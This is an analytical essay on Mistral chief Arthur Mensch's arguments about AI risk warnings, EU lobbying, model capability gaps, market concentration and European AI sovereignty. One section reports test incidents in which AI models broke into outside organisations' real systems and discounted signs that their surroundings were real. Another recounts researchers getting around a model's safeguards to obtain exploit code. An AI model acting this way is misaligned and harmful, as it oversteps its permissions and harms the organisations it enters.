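Mensch has debated Hinton in person at Ifri, a French institute for international relations. According to Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks*, the question was how to anticipate, manage and mitigate the systemic risks of AI on an international scale. The event also covered threats to critical infrastructure and shifts in power between nations, so one could take part without sharing Hinton's worst fears. The argument about distraction and monopolies does not apply to Hinton, so Mensch would have to argue that Hinton is wrong about AI itself.

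Other AI researchers share Hinton's concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The figures are rough, because many of those researchers have ties to industry and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. They still make it hard to argue that two companies' publicists invented the worry.

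None of this proves that the executives are sincere, because they can exploit a fear that scientists honestly hold. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why some regulations have both moral and greedy supporters. His example was laws that close bars on Sunday, which Baptists campaign for and bootleggers profit from.

The warnings cannot have begun as a way to protect OpenAI or Anthropic, because Altman and Amodei were writing about AI's risks before either company existed. In two blog posts in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) while he worked at Google, about five years before Anthropic existed. Both men could have become more cynical since then.

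The accusers also have allies, some of them powerful. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. Constantin quotes both. AFP quoted technology investors as saying that Anthropic wanted the authorities to freeze a ranking in which it stood first. The charge is therefore not especially European. The American investor Marc Andreessen made it before Mensch did, when he applied Yandle's "bootleggers" label to AI companies in June 2023. Six months later, his firm led an investment round in Mistral.

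These statements are not independent confirmation, because Sacks and Michael serve a government that wants American AI to advance quickly, and investors lose money when regulation slows the companies they own. Sacks's wording is also more careful than Mensch's. His point that the laboratories' motives are not purely altruistic is true of almost every company, and the laboratories could still be partly afraid of what they are building.

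An Anthropic researcher who agreed with the warnings resigned in September 2026 and said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Marketing does not easily explain why someone would leave a very well-paid job to criticise their employer, though a resignation is evidence of how strongly a person holds a belief and little evidence that the belief is accurate.

### When tests reached the outside world

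Both sides gained new evidence in the summer of 2026. In July Anthropic described three cases in which its models had reached the internet during a test and entered outside organisations' real systems, and by September it had disclosed a fourth. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission.

These cases weaken what Mensch said in New Delhi. In February, the idea that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes in the outside world could still sound like fiction. By September, Mistral itself was telling AFP that models become powerful actors when they have tools and some freedom to act, and that careless use of agents had already had serious consequences. No one died in the incidents the companies disclosed, and breaking into a computer system is far less serious than taking control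 of the world. But the incidents make it harder to dismiss all talk of uncontrolled AI as a sales tactic.

They give more support to the charge of negligence. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Suitable computing infrastructure, proper monitoring and strict separation of access rights, the precautions on Mistral's list, should catch that sort of error.

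Mensch's other word, "cover", is harder to justify. Anthropic published its own account of these cases, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and a company that wanted to hide its carelessness would have had reason to write less. A subtler complaint, which may have some merit, is that talk of dangerous machines makes an ordinary mistake by engineers look like a mysterious property of AI. But the mistake does not explain everything. Although the engineers were to blame for it, Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, and it is worth knowing that they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

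Mensch also has a commercial interest in attributing the trouble to poor containment rather than to the models. He told CNBC in the same interview that Mistral supplies businesses with systems to monitor their agents, which customers need if poor containment is the problem. Blaming the models would create a problem for every company building more capable ones, including Mistral, which has no plans to slow down.

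### The accusers' own lobbying

Mistral began lobbying within two months of its founding. In June 2023, Cédric O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the EU's draft AI Act would damage the continent's competitiveness. The European Parliament had just voted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

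Mensch wanted the law to regulate the products rather than the models. At a 2023 conference run by Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, he said a model is a tool, "almost as a programming language", and people can write malicious software in any programming language, the site reported. Mistral had recently released its first model, which would give detailed instructions for making a bomb when competitors' models refused. Mensch said this "was not a mistake".

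The comparison between AI models and programming languages has some merit, since a developer cannot foresee every use of a general tool. Accepting it would also shift the legal burden from companies like Mistral to their customers. But an AI model, unlike a programming language, can contain information about how to make a bomb.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha pressed the same case, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued publicly against regulating the underlying technology. Euractiv, a news service that covers the EU, reported in November 2023 that the two companies' efforts were behind much of the French and German governments' resistance. That month France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that developers would write themselves. For a few weeks it seemed the whole law might fail.

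The compromise of December 2023 gave Mistral and Aleph Alpha part of what they wanted. All developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation and a summary of their training data, but developers of open models can leave out some of the documentation. Developers of the most capable models have stricter duties, such as testing for serious risks. The law initially identifies these models by whether their training took more than 10^25 calculations.

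Mistral could say that it was defending newcomers against rules that only large companies could afford to follow, which is the second step of the capture argument. But the exemption it sought would have covered OpenAI and Google too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, argued in *Trojan Horses* (2024) that European start-ups had in effect lobbied on Big Tech's behalf. The suspicion grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake in the company, and released its new flagship model without publishing the weights. Some members of the European Parliament felt Mistral had fooled them.

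Anyone who objects to Mensch's reasoning about Anthropic should also object to the same reasoning about Mistral. Mistral gained from a weaker law, and the timing of the Microsoft deal looked bad, but neither fact shows that Mensch didn't believe his own argument. He had a reason to oppose the rules regardless of the Microsoft deal, and many people with no shares in Mistral also thought the law should target uses of AI.

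In early July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of several dozen European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking the Commission to suspend important parts of the AI Act for two years. But about a week later Mistral became one of the first companies to say it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. The code includes commitments on serious risks, so Mistral accepted in practice some of the duties it had fought in 2023.

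By the autumn of 2026 Mistral was asking for support more than for exemption. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leaned towards encouraging the use of AI rather than the building of European frontier models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded on 15 October with a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender" (Cornelißen 2026, *Mistral-Chef*). This was open advocacy and not improper, but Mensch was asking Europe to prioritise the kind of product that Mistral makes.

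Warnings are a large part of Mensch's own case. In July he told businesses that the providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that this advice steers businesses toward Mistral. *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026) reports that in November he warned that governments could cut European firms off from the best American and Chinese models if they come to treat AI as a weapon of war, and that he called for Europe to go its own way.

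The four-step argument applies to these warnings as well as it does to Amodei's. Fear of dependence leads governments and companies to prefer European suppliers, and Mistral is the largest European supplier of such models, so one could conclude that Mensch spreads the fear to sell its models. That would be unfair to him for the same reason it is unfair to Amodei. The risk of a cut-off depends on what Washington and Beijing are likely to do, and European companies can study that without deciding whether Mensch is sincere.

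## Can one company keep a decisive lead?

Even if AGI is near and everyone who warns about it is sincere, the winner-take-all account still depends on its second and third steps, that the first company to build AGI stays ahead and that staying ahead brings it most of the value or power. A lead is decisive if rivals can no longer catch up with the leader or bargain with it as equals. Mensch doubts that anyone will gain such a lead. Several groups have measured how far behind the followers are, which makes his reasons easier to check.

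### Why Mensch expects several winners

In January 2026 Mensch predicted that power over AI would be multipolar, shared by several countries and companies. Amodei had warned of a "unipolar world" a year earlier. On 22 January Mensch told Bloomberg in Davos that "China is not behind the West" and called the story of American superiority a "fairy tale", according to *Mistral AI CEO Challenges U.S. AI Dominance Claims* (2026), an article by AI CERTs, which sells AI certificates. He thought Chinese open models were stressing American chief executives.

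By the autumn Mensch was making a similar claim for Mistral. In September he told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and, as Constantin reported, that Mistral's next-generation model would close the gap "very significantly". A week later Mistral previewed its new flagship, Large 4, and Mensch discussed it on France Inter. Journal du Net quotes him as saying that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants, while Rakt reports him as saying that it was only a few months behind them. These claims differ, because a company can stay a few months behind without ever catching up.

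The main reason to expect followers to keep pace is that know-how spreads. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and three of them left DeepMind and Meta to found Mistral. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers. This method, called distillation, is much cheaper than working everything out again. *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, mentions reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. Developers also need less computing power each year to get the same result. For these reasons, Bruegel expects "rapid convergence at the frontier" and sees little sense in a race that nobody can dominate for long.

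Distillation brings a follower close to the best model it can access, but does little to help the follower overtake that model. It also stops working if the leader keeps its best model private.

The other European arguments are about money. If several models can do a job equally well, buyers will choose the cheapest, and the leader cannot charge much for being slightly better. Economists call this commoditisation. Some buyers may also refuse to depend on the leader at any price. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to such buyers, namely businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

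### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so these measurements mainly compare China with America and give very little information about Europe.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open-weight model lagged by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The scores came from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched in October to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now had 368. The best American open-weight model,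 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This kind of lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, a gap of 8 points, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points. The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, is 148 to 159, and its range for GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, is 155 to 166.

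Epoch's data allow a rough check of what Mensch said in Davos. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released five days after he spoke, scored 148. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, and GPT-5.2 had reached 154 in December. By this measure China was behind the West, probably by about half a year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was closer when he said in Davos that Chinese models trailed by months. He also said that Chinese developers had yet to innovate beyond the frontier, which is what one would expect if much of their progress comes from imitation. Still, a half-year lead is far from the unassailable superiority that Mensch had set out to deny.

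In October 2026, the apparent gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro widened sharply within four days, though neither model had changed. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and only three points behind the leader, Opus 5.5. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, in which Kimi dropped to 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, a gap of 12 points.

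The new version draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. These are harder for developers to prepare for, deliberately or by accident, than public tests, whose questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum analysis of 17 tests, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

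But the new index also has harder tasks, so part of the drop may reflect a real weakness rather than an inflated score on the old index. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi scored 34%. Kimi scored highest of all models on one of the nine tests, which involves operating a computer through typed commands.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, and in software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026. In a discussion on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a co-author of a proposal for a European "CERN for AI" cited that evaluation as a sign that Chinese models were falling further behind, and suspected Chinese developers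 of reporting inflated results. CAISI has an interest in the results because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants other countries to buy American AI. But its results agree fairly well with those of private testers who have no duty to promote American AI.

Other estimates vary about as much. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* covers a report in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that Chinese open models were four months behind frontier US models and found them much cheaper. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that they have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

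The best Chinese models in late 2026 seem to be three to ten months behind the leading models, and the higher estimates are more believable because they come from private tests. Anthropic described a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, in its paper on China.

All these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Laboratories also have stronger models that nobody outside can use, such as the one OpenAI used to prove a Millennium Prize problem. If a company withholds its best model for half a year, its real lead is about half a year longer than its public lead.

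The second step of the winner-take-all account also predicts that the lead will hold or grow, so the trend matters as much as the size. Raschka's figures show no steady growth. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The LessWrong analysis, however, shows the gap at its smallest around R1's release and wider since. The two methods give conflicting results for R1, the model that frightened American investors most, so relying on either trend would be rash.

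### How far behind is Mistral?

Mistral is further back. Artificial Analysis tested the preview of Large 4 in October 2026 and gave it 38 points on the old index. According to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026), that score matched GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, and ranked 64th of 225 models. Downing (2026) noted in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but scored below open models from four Chinese developers.

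Mistral also did worse on the revised index. Maier (2026) reported in November, in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, that the finished version of Large 4 scores 26. That is 32 points below Claude Opus 5.5, 20 below Kimi K3.1 Pro and 10 below Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells as a small and inexpensive model. (Le Chonk, internet slang for a fat cat, is Large 4's nickname.)

Mistral has improved quickly, though. Artificial Analysis's page about Mistral lists the company's next-best model, Medium 3.5, at only 5 points on the same scale. Between the preview and the final release, Mistral trained Large 4 for another three weeks and raised its score on the typed-commands test from 28% to 41%. It wrote that the gains showed "no signs of saturation", which Maier fairly calls a forecast rather than a result.

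Some of Mistral's other claims need more care. On 29 October it announced that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for coding. It listed Large 4 at 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, and a DeepSeek model at 19.3%. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had published a score of 28% for a version of that DeepSeek model at its highest effort setting. Mistral also claimed the open-weight lead on the typed-commands test with 41%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67%, but that claim was accurate until Moonshot published Kimi's weights six days later.

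Mensch said at the launch that Large 4 surpassed comparable Chinese models on some measures, above all in cybersecurity. On the Cyber Index, Artificial Analysis's overall cybersecurity ranking, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, ahead of several Chinese models but behind one from Xiaomi at 56% and one from DeepSeek at 57%. Large 4 got the highest score of any model on one component, in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Maier explains that some of the strongest closed models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refuse to do this task and so get almost no points. Their low scores therefore don't show that they are less skilled, though a defender may well prefer a model that agrees to help.

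Mensch's October 2026 claim looks too generous on either reading. Large 4 trails Chinese models that are several months behind the American ones, so Mistral must be even further behind. To catch up, it would have to improve faster than Anthropic and OpenAI for a sustained period. Mensch gave himself "a few months", which have not run out, and the jump from 5 points to 26 is a reason not to dismiss him. But improving quickly is much easier from far behind, when others have already shown what works.

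### What happens to a lag when progress speeds up?

Despite all these measurements, people who expect AI to automate AI research can reasonably argue that a delay of a few months may be disastrous once AI improves quickly, even if it is harmless while progress is slow.

If the leader's capability doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times in L months. A rival that is L months behind has the capability the leader had L months ago, which is 2^(−L/d) times what the leader has now.

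With a lag of six months, the rival has 71% of the leader's capability if doubling takes a year. If doubling takes three months, the same lag leaves it with 25%. These figures are illustrative:

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |

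Nobody has a unit for measuring capability, so "twice as capable" is not exact. A model with 26 points on an index is not half as good as one with 52. The table shows only how the gap depends on speed. Raschka's measure would put Kimi roughly in the first row, and the private tests would put it somewhere between the second and the third.

Anthropic's account of the feedback loop is a real problem for Mensch's argument. A lead of a few months is reassuring only if the progress made in a few months remains modest, and Anthropic's account predicts that it will not.

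But the arithmetic holds the lag fixed while everything else speeds up. The lag might shrink too, because a rival also has AI that can do research, even if it is not quite as good. The rival's relative position depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. If the doubling time falls from twelve months to three and the lag falls from six months to one and a half, the rival still has 71% of what the leader has.

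Whether the lag shrinks depends on what causes it. If followers are behind mainly because they have to work out what the leader did, AI systems that do research could shorten the delay a great deal. If they are behind because they lack chips and electricity, such systems will help less, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. The shortages that Mensch pointed to in June do slow the leader too, but they also favour the company that already has the most chips over those with fewer, such as Mistral.

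Secrecy could lengthen the lag. A company whose models did most of its research would have less reason to sell access to its best models and more reason to use them itself. Rivals could then no longer distil those models or even find out how good they were. But the leader might also slow down by choice. OpenAI says it lost real competitive ground by pausing in September, which suggests that it did not have a decisive lead.

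A short lead can still be decisive. Someone who wants a cheaper chatbot can wait six months for one. But if a single government had a model that could find unknown flaws in almost any software, it might need only weeks to break into its rivals' military networks, and getting an equally good model months later would help those rivals little. The evidence about lags therefore counts more strongly against a lasting monopoly over customers than against a brief and dangerous advantage in power.

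### Would the leader collect most of the value?

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. It also pays for the chips and power used for each answer, but a large company can spread the training cost over far more answers.

This favours the leaders, which have far more revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current monthly rate) had reached $14 billion, 35 times Mistral's $400 million at about the same time. OpenAI's had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. At these rates, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would have taken two and a half years of Mistral's revenue and less than a month of Anthropic's.

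Mistral was growing fast, and AI CERTs reported in January that Mensch expected revenue of more than €1 billion by the end of 2026. But €1 billion would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February.

Building a good model costs much less than building the best one. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, those nearly six million chip-hours would cost about $23 million, though salaries, data and failed experiments would add a great deal. Amodei expected a developer to need millions of chips to build AI smarter than almost all humans. There may be room for dozens of companies slightly behind the frontier but only a handful at it.

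The European leaders argue that customers will be happy with a model a step or two behind the best. If most customers already were, companies would struggle to charge a large premium for the best model. Yet Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its index costs $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 58, and $1.27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 55. Some customers evidently pay about eight times as much for a small improvement. This can be rational. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a model that saves an extra ten minutes on a task is worth the difference.

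The premium seems less likely to last for routine work. A company that sorts a million invoices needs a cheap model that is good enough, and gains nothing if the model can also prove theorems. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of such repetitive tasks, and treats their long-term future as more a matter of economics than of ability. The market may split, with high prices for the newest abilities and low prices for older ones.

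Whether one company can keep a decisive lead depends heavily on how easily customers can switch suppliers. An individual programmer can switch very easily. Willison tried the new Kimi on the day it appeared by pointing an existing command at Moonshot's address, since Moonshot's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's. But a bank may have spent a year connecting a model to its records, testing it and persuading its lawyers, and it would have to repeat much of that work with a new supplier. Switching will probably become harder as companies hand longer tasks to AI agents.

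Closed developers also have an advantage in their users. *My bets on open models* suggests that they could train models directly on user feedback, and that this might be the first technical area in which they dominate open models. More users would then provide more feedback to improve the model, which would attract more users. A company that publishes its weights often never learns how people use them.

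The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra weighed many of these forces in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They found fierce competition among the leading developers at the time, but also large economies of scale, which come from spreading fixed costs, and economies of scope, which come from using one model for many purposes. They worried that the market could tip, meaning that a small advantage would reinforce itself until one company had most of the customers. They also worried about companies that own several stages of production, because a firm that sells both the computing and the model can put a rival that rents its computers at a disadvantage. The paper warns of a tendency toward concentration, but its description of the market in 2024 fits Mensch's view rather well.

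If investors believe that only the leading company will survive, their belief can help make it true. They give their money to the leader, which uses it to buy more chips. Mistral's €3 billion would be of limited use against rivals that can raise ten times as much.

In *Who Wins AI?* (December 2026), Maximilian Gahntz treats the outcome as open. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla and an adviser to the Economic Democracy Fund, openly wants a less concentrated industry. He lays out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

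| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Likely result for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Europe no longer suffers from its lack of frontier laboratories, but it still runs AI on foreign infrastructure |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Application developers have an opening, while value concentrates in infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general purposes | Low | This is Europe's strongest scenario, because its industries have data that others lack |
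| Big AI | No | High | Europe can do little more than manage its dependence |

The names come from two markets in which being first to a discovery brings no lasting profit. Many companies can make the same generic drugs, and they sell them at low prices. Brent crude is also the same whoever sells it, but only a very large company can drill for it in the North Sea.

Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the frontier laboratories' valuations, and even there he expects them to share the profits of an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Application developers do best when models are cheap and interchangeable. Chipmakers and data centre owners do well in all four scenarios, so the most reliable winner of the AI race may be a company that does not build frontier models. Nvidia could be that company, since Mistral and most of its rivals train on its chips.

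The evidence from late 2026 best fits Big AI at the top of the market, where prices are high, the two leading companies earn many times what Mistral does, and private tests show a clear gap between their models and the rest. The lower tier, where Kimi, DeepSeek and Mistral compete, looks more like Generic AI. A buyer who believes that lower-tier models will soon be good enough for nearly everything should agree with Mensch on step 3. But much of buyers' spending in 2026 has still gone to the best models, even though cheaper ones were improving quickly.

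### One winner or a few?

The record so far gives little support to the claim that a single company will pull away. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI had the highest score in August 2025 with GPT-5. Google overtook it in November, OpenAI regained first place in December, Google took it again in February 2026, and OpenAI was back in front in March. Some of these margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which suggests that nobody was far ahead. By the autumn, Anthropic led the rankings of Artificial Analysis, whose new index includes nine tests. Five companies, one of them Chinese, held first place on at least one of those tests.

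Someone who expects AI research to be automated can reply that the feedback loop has only just begun, so a close race is to be expected at this stage. That may be right, but it predicts that the future will differ from the past, and it needs separate evidence, such as a lead that grows over several consecutive releases.

Showing that the race will have no single winner falls far short of showing that Mistral will be one of the winners. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the October index, with Google next. This oligopoly refutes the strict winner-take-all account, but Europe has no model near the front.

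Large passenger jets are a useful comparison. Boeing has never won that market outright, because Airbus is at least as big. But a country that wants to buy large jets still has only two main suppliers, and engineers in Brazil or Japan who would like to build their own gain nothing from there being two winners instead of one. Europe has a place in that market because several governments supported Airbus for decades before it caught up. Mensch could cite this as proof that Europe can join an oligopoly late. A sceptic could answer that aircraft improve slowly, which gave Airbus time that an AI company does not have.

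Bruegel shares the belief that leads are temporary but concludes instead that Europe doesn't need one and should focus on using AI well in its factories and offices. In the discussion on Silicon Continent, one of the newsletter's writers recommended that Europe deliberately stay several tiers behind the frontier to keep some choice at a bearable price. Another participant doubted that a few sellers could keep prices high, since it is very difficult for more than two companies to avoid competing without an explicit agreement.

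If that is right, European customers could do fairly well out of an American oligopoly. Several suppliers would compete for their business, and customers could threaten to switch to cheaper open models. This would protect them from high prices, but much less from a US government decision to bar all those suppliers from selling to Europe.

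## What do open and sovereign models protect against?

Mensch argues that customers should control the AI they use, so that they are protected against the threat of a cut-off. In a speech at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he called for AI for "empowerment and not for dominance". Almost everyone would agree with that goal, including Altman and Zuckerberg, but what he told businesses in July was specific enough to check.

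Mistral CEO Mensch wrote on LinkedIn that the makers of closed models were gaining "immense leverage" over their customers. He argued that when a company connects a model to its internal records, the provider sees how the business works and learns from it. He added that some labs had used such information to target their most successful customers, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*. He advised companies to keep their data in open systems, set their own rules for what AI may see, and train their own models.

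The complaint about data has some basis. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it needed the data to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and admitted that the policy had a real downside with customers. The charge about targeting customers is weaker. AI laboratories do compete with some of their customers, for example in coding tools, but as Stan pointed out, Mensch offered no evidence that they use customers' information to pick their targets. They would have little need to, since monthly bills already show which customers are growing fastest.

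Closed providers also have leverage because they can switch a model off. A few weeks before Mensch's post, one of them had done so.

### What happened in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US government, which cited national security.

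The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. This was not an order for a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, although people often describe it as one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off its American customers too because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A European customer would have lost access either way. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

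The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept Europeans from using an American model while leaving them free to get the same help from a Chinese one.

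The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users got it back the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, the figure usually given, as in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), but customers waited slightly longer. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

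A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), describes unnamed European banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly losing their best tool when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models had been out for three days, which is too short a time for most hospitals to adopt them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the companies most exposed were those whose software automatically adopts the newest model.

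The direct damage was therefore probably small, but the precedent is important. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request. Europeans may face delays in getting new models more often than they suddenly lose access to existing ones.

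### Control, layer by layer

A customer can control some parts of an AI system and depend on other companies for the rest. The parts the customer controls determine how much it can still do in a crisis.

| What the customer has | If the supplier raises prices | If the supplier withdraws a version | If a government orders the supplier to cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an account with a closed model | It pays or leaves | It moves to a version still on offer | It loses access, perhaps the same day |
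| A copy of the weights | It keeps using its copy | It keeps the old version | It keeps using its copy, without updates |
| A licence that lets any company host the model | It finds a cheaper host | It finds a host that still offers the version | It moves to a host outside that government's reach |
| Its own data, prompts and tests | It can quickly try a cheaper model | It can check a replacement before switching | It can start again with another supplier |
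| Its own servers | It pays only its own running costs | It decides when to upgrade | It carries on, provided it also has the weights |
| Its own chips | It puts off buying more | It keeps the old ones running | It carries on but cannot expand |
| Its own source of electricity | It avoids part of the increase | Not applicable | It carries on for as long as the source lasts |
| The ability to train models | It can build a replacement, at great expense | It can develop the old version further | It can go on improving what it has |

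A copy of the weights gives the best protection against an order like the one in June, because an order to the developer cannot delete a file from a hospital's server. What the hospital may do with the file depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, lets anyone run, change and sell the model, and the developer cannot take those rights back for a version it has already released. Other licences impose conditions. Cornelißen gives the examples of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose makers can change the conditions with the next version.

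The cheapest protection is to prepare for a change of supplier. Cornelißen recommends that teams write their software so that prompts and tests don't depend on one supplier, and choose in advance a replacement they could run themselves if necessary. He would judge any arrangement by what it would cost to leave. Buying European is not enough by that test, because a company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris depends on an outside supplier as much as if the model came from San Francisco, although different laws apply.

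A company that controls its data can also use it to improve a model. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, on Bridgewater's own assessments of financial documents. They reported that the trained model was 84.7% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The Decoder notes that both companies have something to sell and that the large laboratories could buy or create similar data. The experiment still supports Mensch's advice, at least for companies with unpublished knowledge.

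Hosting a model in Europe gives only limited protection. In August 2026 Mistral began letting all customers choose whether its models process their data in Europe or the United States, with exceptions for some transfers to subcontractors elsewhere (*In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). That choice helps a hospital comply with privacy law. But the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so it would have barred them from using Fable even if it had been hosted in a Frankfurt data centre.

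Chips are the layer of AI that Europe controls least. At a conference in June, Mistral's Timothée Lacroix said of advanced American chips, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe" (reported in Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). An American ban on exports would leave the chips already in Europe running, so a hospital could keep using its server until it broke. A developer that needs thousands of new chips for its next model would be affected much sooner. Such a ban is plausible. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip exports that would have covered Poland, Portugal and several other EU countries. The Trump administration dropped them that May, before they took effect.

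Electricity is easier to control, since no American official can switch off a French power station, but Europe is short of data centres to use it in. 虎嗅网 cites a warning by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, that this shortage could grow to more than six times its present size within ten years.

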